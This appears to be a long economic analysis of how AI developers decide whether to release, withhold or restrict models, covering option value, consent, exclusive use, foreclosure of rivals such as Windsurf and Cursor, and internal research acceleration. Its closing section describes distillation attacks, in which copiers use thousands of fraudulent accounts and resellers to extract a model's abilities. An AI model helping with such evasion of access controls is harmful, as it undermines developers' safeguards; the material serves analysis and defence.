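Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They also leave out rules that could prevent misuse, and accept that with such rules, faster adoption might be best. In addition, one developer cannot create decades of delay by itself while open models trail the best closed ones by only months.

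If people can discover a system's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this possibility over two periods. Suppose that using AI brings $10 billion of benefits in each period, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it would do $40 billion of damage. The expected loss in the first period is $2 billion (0.3 × 40 − 10). Full use also reveals whether the system is harmful, so society can then stop or safely continue. If the second period is discounted by 10%, the chance to continue is worth $6.3 billion (0.7 × 0.9 × 10). This exceeds the expected first-period loss, so trying the system is worthwhile overall.

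That result holds only if society can stop using the technology. In Gans's model, with a 20% chance of harm and the same costs and benefits, the best plan is full use straight away if society can reverse it, but only about 70% of full use in the first period if it can't.

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn a similar distinction for land. An oil company can't learn what lies under the sea without drilling, which strengthens the case for drilling a few exploratory wells. How much it should drill depends on how quickly it learns. For AI, hosted access can serve as the exploratory well, because the developer sees how people use the system and can still shut off access. Publishing the weights would provide much the same information but give up that control. Laboratory tests can add information that doesn't depend on use.

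Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and doesn't fully count the harm it does to others. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator has no reason to abandon this policy later. Slow expansion can also give people time to build defences. For hosted access, the cap could limit the number of users or the tasks the model may perform. The result assumes that the regulator can observe the expansion and enforce the cap.

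Some people use the same theory to argue against restrictions. *The Value of Waiting*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that governments should often wait to see where problems arise before they regulate AI, because a rushed law might be a mistake and could be hard to repeal. But repealing a bad law is easier than recalling published model weights, so waiting to regulate is safer when a developer can still withdraw its model than when it is about to release the weights openly.

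Withholding a model can also do permanent harm. Information gained by waiting doesn't help a patient who dies because a treatment arrived a year late, and a company might use that year to build a lasting lead. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where delay can avoid unrecoverable spending but also allow irreversible warming. Option value is a strong argument for offering hosted access before open weights, but a weak one for keeping a model inside the company.

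### Rights and consent

A positive total can hide the fact that some people gain by endangering others. Suppose 100 million users each gain $2,000 a year from a system, for a total of $200 billion. The system also exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to an extra one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. Valuing each death at $10 million puts the yearly cost of this risk at $10 per person, or $80 billion in all. The net gain is $120 billion a year, but a farmer who never uses AI bears the risk and receives nothing.

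The users could pay everyone $10 and still be $120 billion better off. Economists call a policy a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, even if nobody makes the payment. The farmer's complaint is that somebody else chose to put the farmer's life at risk for their own benefit, without the farmer's agreement and without giving anything in return. This objection counts against broad access when its dangers fall on outsiders, and it is strongest when the danger is death, since no later payment can compensate someone who has died.

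But people accept similar risks from other technologies, such as aircraft, which sometimes crash into the homes of people who never fly. If every new risk needed everybody's consent, one person could veto almost any invention. Restricting access would fail the same test, because the patients and small businesses that lose access haven't agreed to it. A more workable rule would limit the risk that a release may impose on any one person, make developers pay for harm, and leave the decision to a body that answers to the people at risk. A private company choosing on its own doesn't meet that last condition, whether it publishes a model or keeps it.

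Rights can also be a reason to give access. A developer that refuses every security researcher from a certain country burdens many people because of what a few might do. Hosted systems can expose users' private work to the supplier, and they let the supplier censor or cut off people it dislikes. Commey lists surveillance, discriminatory denial and censorship among the risks that the model doesn't represent separately. These risks can affect the total only through the general figures for benefits and one-off losses, so a large enough gain elsewhere would cancel them out.

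Sen's broad version of cost-benefit analysis would count these wrongs directly, but someone would still have to decide how much benefit outweighs each one. A stricter approach treats some rights as limits. The analyst rejects any policy that crosses a limit, such as a maximum risk to each person or a ban on exclusion by nationality, and chooses the remaining policy with the highest total. This protects the farmer better, but it can produce strange results near the limit. If the maximum is one death per million people a year, a policy at 1.01 loses to one at 0.99, even if the first would save far more lives in other ways. Many people who believe in rights therefore allow exceptions when respecting them would lead to disaster, so they too have to estimate how large the disaster would be.

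## When a developer earns more by using a model than by selling it

A private developer considers its own profit, so it will sell access to a model only if the revenue from new users (R) exceeds the exclusive profit it gives up by doing so (X). For most products, X is close to zero. A bakery, for example, loses no advantage when it sells a loaf. But somebody who buys access to a very capable model can do much of what the developer could have done with it, and may become a competitor. A developer well ahead of everyone else can sell access to its best model, or it can keep the model and sell only what the model helps it produce, such as software, new drugs or shares in an investment fund.

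### Fees and lost profits

Patent owners have faced this choice for a long time. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, divide the effect of granting a licence into two parts. The *revenue effect* is the fee, which the licensee pays out of its profits. *Rent dissipation* is the profit the owner loses because the licensee now competes with it. Let π(*N*) be what each firm earns when *N* firms share a market. If the owner can take the licensee's whole profit as its fee, one more licence changes the owner's income by:

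> gain from one more licence = 2π(*N* + 1) − π(*N*)

An owner with no competitors compares the combined profit of two competing firms, 2π(2), with the profit of a monopolist, π(1). The combined profit is normally smaller, so the owner normally keeps the technology to itself.

Suppose the developer uses its model to run a bookkeeping service with the same demand as the earlier subscription example, P = 100 − Q, and the same cost of $10 per customer. As the only seller, it charges $55, serves 45 customers and earns $2,025. If it licenses the model to a second firm, and each firm decides how many customers to serve given what the other is doing, each serves 30. The price falls to $40 and each firm earns $900. Even if the developer takes all of the second firm's profit, it ends up with $1,800, which is $225 less than before, so it refuses the licence. Customers would have gained $787.50 from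 the lower price, so society loses a net gain of $562.50. The developer has no reason to count the customers' gain because it can't charge them for what competition would have saved them.

However, many firms license their technology. Texas Instruments earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its net income over those years. Firms often license because the licensee can do something they can't. A developer might earn $10 million by using its model in its own hospital-scheduling software, while an established supplier with thousands of hospital customers could earn an extra $50 million with the same model. If the developer can charge the supplier half of that, it earns $25 million by selling the model instead of $10 million by using it.

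Arora and Fosfuri also find that research laboratories license more than manufacturers, other things being equal, because a laboratory has no product whose profits a licensee could erode. AI developers used to resemble laboratories more than they do now. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* points to Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, and to OpenAI's effort to turn ChatGPT into a single app that also writes software. Each new product takes the developer into another market where it may compete with its customers. If another developer sells a similar model, selling can become more attractive, because that rival bears part of the profit lost to customers' competing products.

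### Traders and plumbers

How much new users reduce the profit from a model depends on what they use it for. Suppose a model can spot mispriced shares. One user would earn $100 million a year from it, but two would earn only $80 million between them and ten only $20 million, because they bid against each other and the price corrects sooner. If the users were instead in unrelated trades, such as plumbing supplies, translation and dental equipment, each might earn an extra $10 million whatever the others did.

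| Users | Total profit from share trading | Total profit in unrelated trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $80 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $100 million |

In share trading, the developer earns the most by keeping the model to itself. Even if it could collect every dollar its users made, it would earn $80 million less with ten users than with one.

Most of that $80 million goes to the investors on the other side of the trades, who get better prices. Society gains from wider access only if more accurate prices are worth more than the extra computing needed to produce them. Suppose ten users would spend $5 million more on computing than one, and better prices would lead to $15 million in gains from trades that otherwise wouldn't happen. Society would then gain $10 million from wider access. If the extra computing cost $20 million instead, society would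 lose $5 million. The developer keeps the model to itself in both cases, because it receives neither the gains from the additional trades nor the other investors' gains from better prices.

In the unrelated trades, ten users create $100 million of value and one creates $10 million, so society does better with ten. The developer also does better by selling if it can charge the ten users more than a tenth of what they gain. With a thousand users, it would need to charge only more than a thousandth. Selling is then better for both the developer and society, although the developer may still set its price too high.

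The developer could try to run all thousand businesses itself and keep the whole profit, but each one needs customers, staff, premises and permits, and a firm can't acquire these in a thousand industries at once. Arora and Fosfuri mention such limits on a firm's growth as a reason to license. Better AI could weaken this reason, because if a model could set up and manage a business with little human help, the developer would need the plumbing supplier's experience less.

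### Selling a weaker version

A general-purpose model is useful to both a trader and a plumbing supplier, so a developer that sells to one can't easily avoid selling to the other. But the developer can sell everyone a weaker model and keep the best one for itself.

Sellers of financial information have a similar option. *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (García and Sangiorgi, 2011) finds that such a seller should either sell very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or sell information as precise as possible to a small number. Selling widely spreads risk, since many investors with small stakes will accept a gamble that a few would find too dangerous. The seller can also put different errors into each buyer's copy, so that the buyers' trades don't reveal all the information at once.

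Sellers of information outside finance face the same temptation. *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) studies a monopolist that sells information to competing firms and can deliberately make it less accurate than what it knows. *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (2025) studies a simpler setting, in which each buyer has only two possible actions, and shows that the seller can do best by selling nothing when competition among the firms is intense enough.

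Selling a weaker model does more damage than selling a deliberately vague stock tip, because the weaker model is also worse for customers who don't compete with the seller. Suppose the best model is worth $10 million a year to each of 1,000 unrelated businesses, and the previous one is worth $8 million. If the developer can charge 60% of a model's value, it earns $6 billion a year from selling the best model and $4.8 billion from selling the previous one. It therefore earns more by selling only the previous model if exclusive use of the best one brings in more than $1.2 billion. If exclusive use brings in $1.5 billion, all of it taken from other traders, the developer gains $300 million by withholding the model, while society loses the $2 billion in extra value that the businesses would have got from it.

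A developer is more tempted to withhold its best model when it collects less of the value the model creates. If it could charge businesses only 7% of that value, roughly the share of American gains from AI tools that didn't go to consumers in 2024, selling them the weaker model instead would cost it $140 million in fees. It would keep the best model for any exclusive use worth more than that, although the businesses and the developer together would still lose $2 billion of value.

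*Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares selling information to traders with selling shares in a portfolio that the seller manages with it. Direct sale lets the seller extract more of what the information is worth to buyers, while indirect sale gives the seller more control over how they use it. The closest AI equivalent of indirect sale would be to sell finished work, such as an investment fund or a completed program, instead of the model. The public still gets something this way, unlike under total secrecy. In the bookkeeping example, 45 people buy the service even though no other firm can use the model behind it.

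Hosted access falls between the two. The developer can charge by the token, so a trading firm that runs the model all day pays more than a plumbing supplier that uses it for invoices. But the charge depends on how much computing the firm uses, and one short answer might reveal a trade worth millions.

### Chips and faster research

Serving customers of a hosted model takes up chips that the developer could use for its own research. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, highlighted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI systems could bid up the price of computing power tenfold or more. A higher price alone is no reason to turn customers away, since some will pay it. The developer will keep the chips for its own research if that research is worth more to it than the highest outside bid.

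Research has become a more valuable use of a model because models can now do more of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its model, Claude. The index runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, Claude *leads*, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It at least *collaborated* on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large parts of a task under close direction, and it did none of the work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

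The index is self-reported, and it measures who does the work, not how fast the whole project moves. Reviewing and choosing between ideas can hold up a laboratory, just as reviewing code holds up a software team. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

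In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, went further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's, because METR compared two periods and Anthropic compared its research with and without AI.

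Anthropic itself seems close to accepting a figure of two. It said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

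Outsiders can't properly check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons assume that rivals would benefit from knowing how Anthropic does it.

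Faster research doesn't by itself justify withholding a model, because a developer can sell the model while using it in-house. Anthropic was selling Claude throughout the period METR studied. Withholding a model helps the developer's research only if it frees up chips or prevents rivals from using the model in their own research.

Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion a month after the cost of serving it, and the developer would keep 80% of that income if it offered only its previous model. Withholding the new model for six months would then cost $2.4 billion. Suppose also that each month of extra lead is worth $1 billion. If the chips freed by withholding the model make research 10% faster, the developer gains 0.6 months of lead, worth $600 million, and earns more by selling. If they make research 50% faster, it gains three months, worth $3 billion, and earns more by withholding. It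 breaks even at 40%. The break-even point would be lower if the next model sped up research further, because the extra lead would then grow.

But the $2.4 billion from customers could also pay for research. The rental price of one of Nvidia's most advanced chips reached $4.08 an hour in spring 2026. At that price, the money would cover about 134,000 of them for the six months. A developer that can rent as many chips as it wants has little reason to take chips away from paying customers. The conflict becomes serious when no more chips are available at a reasonable price.

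### The gap between internal and public models

Some unreleased models have clearly been better than anything on sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 without plans for a public release, and the model led on 17 of the 18 tests in the company's own report (Buntz, 2026, *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*). On the remaining one, a test of general knowledge in many languages, it was about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

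The gap between internal and public models may be larger in research than general tests suggest. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which a model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. But the two models are nearly a year apart, so most of the difference probably reflects ordinary progress. A fair comparison would test the best internal model and the best public one on the same day.

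Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast the field is moving. Zvi reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate hadn't changed.

None of these figures shows that a developer is withholding models for profit. Every developer has a newer model in testing than the one it sells, and may delay release longer for safety reasons. To tell these motives apart, outsiders would need regular data on internal models, which they rarely get. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

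The evidence that companies release can be weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the report gave too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

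### Why developers still need customers

A developer that kept its best models for its own products would probably lose much of its income from selling access by the token. Big Technology thinks developers may hold them back anyway if their lead is narrow, but calls the lost income a real concern for companies preparing to go public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, cites reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

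Exclusive uses would have to earn a great deal to replace that income. A developer that spends $50 billion a year would need 500 opportunities as good as the $100 million trading strategy to cover its spending, and many of those would soon earn less as rivals caught up. Customers pay every month, and their payments help convince lenders and investors that the developer can afford its next data centre.

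A share sale doesn't always favour broad access. It encourages a company to show growing sales beforehand, but it also brings in cash, so the company can afford to lose some customers afterwards. The new shareholders will want the most profitable strategy, whether that means selling the model or using it.

A developer might also lose less revenue than Big Technology suggests if it withholds only its newest model. Willison (2026) reports figures from Ramp, which estimates AI spending from the bills of 70,000 businesses that use its payment cards. In July 2026, Anthropic's top model, Fable 5, accounted for 8.0% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic models, while the older and cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0%. If Fable 5 had been unavailable, some of that 8% would probably have gone to other Anthropic models. But some businesses may choose a supplier for its best model and then do most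 of their work with a cheaper one, and they might leave if the best model became unavailable.

Customers also teach a developer what its models are good for and where they fail. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over that period. A company couldn't have learned how such a varied group of people works by studying only its own engineers.

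Large numbers of sessions help most with finding rare problems. An error that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear about four times in 400,000 sessions, but 10,000 in-house sessions would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Each additional user adds less information, however, because the next 400,000 sessions mostly repeat what the first 400,000 showed. A developer could therefore learn a good deal from a limited release without giving most people access.

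### What developers promise

OpenAI has promised broad access more explicitly than the economics would suggest. In June 2026, its chief executive and chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that everyone should be able to use as much AI as they need (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They named three goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They argued that widely shared power makes societies more resilient. A few days earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda that promised to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few".

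Altman has also explicitly rejected hoarding. In an interview that Big Technology quotes, he said of OpenAI's best models, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing".

OpenAI's goals of automating research and giving everyone a personal AGI could conflict when chips are scarce, because the same chips can't do both at once. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, but they don't say which goal would come first. They also give no price or release date for the personal AGI, and no limit on how far the public's version may fall behind the company's own. OpenAI could satisfy the wording of their post by giving everyone a free but much weaker model, while keeping a large advantage for itself.

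OpenAI has some legal obligations, but they mostly concern safety. Not For Private Gain describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. When directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A committee of the non-profit that oversees the company can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice.

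These powers can stop a release but can't force one. None of the concessions that Not For Private Gain describes obliges OpenAI to sell its best model, and the mission doesn't clearly require it either. A company could argue that it benefits humanity by keeping the model, inventing medicines with it and giving away some of the profit. The non-profit's board could push for wider access, since it can appoint and remove the company's directors. But apart from Kolter, everyone on that board also sits on the company's board, and the committee has part-time members and no publicly known dedicated staff.

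A company can also rewrite its own principles. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's 2026 principles with its 2018 Charter. Both say that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but the Charter also said that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, so the older promises may still have some force. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it stands by the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

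A promise about access would be stronger if outsiders could check it. A developer could agree to let an independent tester compare its best internal model with its best public one every quarter, and to explain why if the public model is more than, say, six months behind. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such a comparison is possible, since the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models. The promise would need an exception for models that are too dangerous to release. The tester would also have to judge the danger, because a developer that alone decided when the exception applied could withhold a model for profit and give safety as the reason.

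## Refusing or degrading access for rivals

A developer that sells its best model to the public may still refuse it to some customers, or give them worse service, because they compete with its own products. For example, the coding tool Replit uses Anthropic's Claude and competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Economists call it *foreclosure* when a supplier tries to weaken customers that compete with it by refusing or degrading something they need.

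Foreclosure costs the supplier fees, so it pays only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the supplier's own product. Suppose an AI developer supplies its model to a rival coding tool with 100,000 customers. After computing costs, it earns $3 a month in fees per customer, but it would earn $12 a month from each customer who switched to its own tool. Cutting off the rival would cost the developer $300,000 a month, so more than 25,000 customers would have to switch for it to profit. If the rival can move to another company's model within days, few customers will leave, and the developer will lose the fees and gain little in return.

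### When worse service pays

A supplier can disadvantage a rival without cutting it off completely. It can answer the rival's requests more slowly, accept only shorter documents from it or hold back new features, and outsiders may not notice. If the supplier runs an assistant that chooses between apps for the user, it can also steer people towards its own apps. In the working paper *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) tried to work out when such conduct is profitable.

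In Besanson's model, one company runs an AI model and sells an app built on it. Several rivals of equal size pay the company for access and sell apps of their own, and customers choose between the apps by quality and price. The company gives its own app better service than its rivals get if:

> *α* × *m* × *s_U* × [(1 − *s_U*) + *s*] > *p* × *ρ* × *η* ÷ *q*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
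| *α* | Share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model | 0.75 |
| *m* | The company's profit margin on each customer of its own app | 0.5 |
| *s_U* | Market share of the company's own app | 0.4 |
| *s* | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| *p* | Fee a rival pays for access | 0.15 |
| *ρ* | Probability that a rival builds on the company's model | 0.5 |
| *η* | Percentage rise in that probability when service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
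| *q* | Quality of the service rivals get, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The left side is what the company gains from customers who choose its app over a rival's, and the right side is the fees it loses when rivals stay away. In the example, *α* and *m* are Besanson's figures for OpenAI, and *p*, *ρ* and *η* are the paper's standard values. The market shares and *q* are invented. The left side is 0.105 and the right side is 0.075, so the company favours its own app.

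If the fee doubles to 0.30 and nothing else changes, the right side rises to 0.15 and discrimination is no longer profitable. The two sides are equal at a fee of 0.21. A company that earns more from each rival has more to lose by driving it away. A rule that lowered fees without policing service quality could therefore make discrimination worse.

Improving the company's own app accounts for 0.09 of the 0.105. Making a rival's app worse accounts for only 0.015, much less than the 0.075 in lost fees. So in this formula, the company's gain comes mostly from favoring its own product. Deliberate sabotage would need a larger reward, for example if the rival had a big market share and most of its customers would move to the company's app.

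The incentive also depends on how easily rivals can leave. Besanson describes a supplier that treats everyone well at first, waits for other firms to build their products around its model, and then worsens the service. Suppose a rival earns $20 million a year with this supplier, could earn the same with another, and would have to spend $5 million to move. The supplier can worsen the service until the rival earns just over $15 million, and the rival will still stay for that year. Firms that expect this may never build on the model.

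### How much the model can show

The model has only one supplier, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading AI models to businesses. Besanson argues that many customers still depend on one supplier in practice, because they have built their software around its model. But software that sends each request to whichever model suits it best is making this dependence less common and weakening the incentive to discriminate.

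The numbers are also weak. Besanson set several of them by judgement and presents the results as a rough ranking of risks, with Google and OpenAI at the top. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, Google would serve its own apps 0.27 better than its rivals' apps. But with the values the paper lists for Google, including 20 rivals, the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08, even if Google lost no fees. The example above has a similar problem. If the company can choose *q*, at the paper's standard cost of providing quality and with market shares unchanged, it serves its rivals better than its own app, picking about 0.19 for them and 0.09 for itself. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what raises or lowers the incentive than for predicting what any company will do.

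There is also no direct evidence of degraded service. Besanson found no public sign, as of April 2026, that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code over other coding tools built on Claude. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse and guessed that the company had moved chips to its newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A chip shortage or a change in what people were asking the model to do could have looked the same from outside as deliberate degradation.

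### A stronger model for chosen partners

A company can also give selected partners a stronger model than other customers can buy. Besanson measures such an arrangement with two numbers. The *tier gap*, τ, is the difference in capability between the strongest model and the best public one, as a fraction of the strongest model's capability. If they score 90 and 60 on the relevant tests, the tier gap is one-third. *Partner exclusivity*, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the stronger model. The company's gain from foreclosure rises with each number as long as the other is above zero, because partners get little advantage unless their model is both better than the public one and unavailable to other customers.

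For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a small group of partners for defensive security work, Besanson put the tier gap at 0.25 to 0.40 and partner exclusivity at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which Besanson suggests regulators should look closer. The 0.95 seems too low. Under the paper's own definition, its figures of about 12 partners and more than 300,000 business customers would put exclusivity at almost exactly 1. Correcting this raises the range only slightly, to 0.25–0.40.

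Besanson argues that this kind of advantage lasts as long as the company keeps the stronger model back, but that seems too strong. The gap between the company's own two models lasts that long, but customers shut out of the stronger one can buy from another company. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview.

A restriction that profits the company can still be good for society. Suppose limiting a model to a few partners costs everyone else $10 billion in lost uses and weaker competition, while releasing it to everyone would cause $50 billion in expected damage. The restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of that damage. Besanson accepts this but treats a restriction that prevents almost none of the damage as foreclosure that uses safety as an excuse.

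The choice of partners can help show whether a company is restricting access to weaken its competitors, because a company with that aim would leave them out. Anthropic's partners included Google and Microsoft, two of its competitors. This is evidence against foreclosure of those two firms, but it is little evidence either way about smaller companies that weren't invited.

### Windsurf and Cursor

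In the clearest known cases, the supplier announced that it was cutting off a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf got less than a week's notice and said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Its users could still reach some Claude models by connecting their own Anthropic accounts to the tool.

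Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the takeover reports were the main reason, because selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd". He said a shortage of computing power also played a part. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) saw the episode as a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" against a competitor.

But Anthropic kept supplying other competitors of Claude Code. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that when Claude 4 launched, shortly before Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to get direct access on the first day while Windsurf got none. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had as much reason to refuse them. A wish to keep Claude away from a rival model developer explains the difference better. Scarcity could explain why Anthropic had to turn somebody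 away, but not why it chose Windsurf.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor a year later. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion to get a coding tool that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (Fortune, 2026). On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then.

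OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the main reason. The company said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Benzinga (2026), he testified that xAI had used OpenAI's models to help train its chatbot, Grok. OpenAI added that it needed to be sure customers would use its next model, Astra, within its terms. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner, so it couldn't wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

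The research firm IDC thought the decision would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into "a competitive instrument" (*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). The damage to Cursor would probably have been small. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of the company's AI traffic (Hart, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, 2026). Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but within hours OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor (The Star, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026).

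OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. This is consistent with OpenAI's stated reason for refusing access, which better protections would remove.

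Less principled motives could also explain it. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either, and the companies haven't published the financial terms or the new protections.

Both disputes began when another company that builds leading models took control of a coding tool, or seemed about to. Besanson's formula doesn't cover this situation, because the rivals in it only make apps. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years before Cursor changed owners in August. A developer in this position probably worries more about a rival learning to copy its model than about losing customers for its coding tool.

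### Copying a model through its answers

Developers use contracts to try to prevent copying. Their terms of service commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. A customer may use Claude to make a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, but not to train a model that competes with Claude. OpenAI noted that xAI's own terms are similar to the ones xAI broke.

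Such terms restrict customers, but they can also make a developer more willing to sell. Suppose a customer would pay $5 million in fees but has a 10% chance of using the model to build a rival that costs the developer $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so the developer refuses. If an enforceable contract cuts the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the developer sells.

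The usual method of copying is *distillation*. The copier sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work, then train the weaker model on those grades. The copier never gets the stronger model's weights, but its model picks up some of the abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

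Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax made more than 13 million, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

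Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through companies that resell access. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). That is about 640,000 a day.

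All of these figures come from Anthropic. The company said it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account data, partly with help from other firms, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copiers' models improved.

Copying is tempting because the exchanges cost little compared with developing a new model. If each of the 16.6 million exchanges used 10,000 tokens, they would total 166 billion tokens and cost roughly $310,000 at $1.86 per million, the average price of closed models in 2025. Claude's best models cost more than the average, but even ten times as much would be small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that Ramzanali and Wheeler say a new model can cost. The copier saves only part of that, because it still has to build and train its own model. OpenAI's API handled the same volume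 of tokens about every 11 minutes in March 2026, so this traffic is probably hard to find among everyone else's.

### Security or protected profits

Anthropic argues for stopping distillation mainly on security grounds. A copied model probably won't keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop weapons or attack computers, and whoever copied it may publish the weights. A copy adds little danger, though, if an equally capable open model already exists.

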